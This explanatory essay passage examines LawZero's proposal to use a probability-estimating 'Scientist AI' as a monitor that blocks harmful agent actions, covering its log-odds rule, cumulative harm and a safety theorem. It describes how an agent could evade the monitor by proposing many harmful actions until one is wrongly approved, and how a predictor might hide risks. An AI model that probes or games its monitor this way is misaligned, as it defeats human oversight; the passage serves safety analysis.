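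The main practical objection is that companies want AI agents that carry out tasks, and they train these agents with reinforcement learning. A system that only estimates probabilities can't replace these agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the predictor to check them instead. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and a separate rule blocks the action if that chance is too high.

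The rule in the 2026 paper compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if the system withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the log-odds rise by 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

Checking each answer separately can miss harm that builds up. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, the chance of harm rises from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent, although every answer is far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and separately assume that the whole series of answers stays safe. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in a medical emergency.

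An agent can also search for the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful actions, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 100 different harmful actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Training the agent to get its actions approved would raise that chance. So a predictor that is accurate on ordinary actions may not be accurate on the actions an agent selects.

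The safety theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself might systematically hide risks. Under the theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines once C exists, so the safety case depends on both numbers being small.

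Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny with a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals for each of them. If 1 percent of predictors make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a network's errors on similar questions are usually related. If 1 percent of predictors treated flattery as always harmless, and this caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1 percent. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect the loss. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

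Bengio now also wants to build agents from the predictor. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that similar mathematics could train an agent with the same guarantees. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work. Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and that some expect it to arrive too late because leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

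Researchers could test this approach with less compute before training a Scientist AI from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their training objective to fine-tune an existing language model on data that separate claims from facts. Researchers could then check whether the model answers "Is this true?" and "Would an expert say this?" differently on questions where the experts were wrong.
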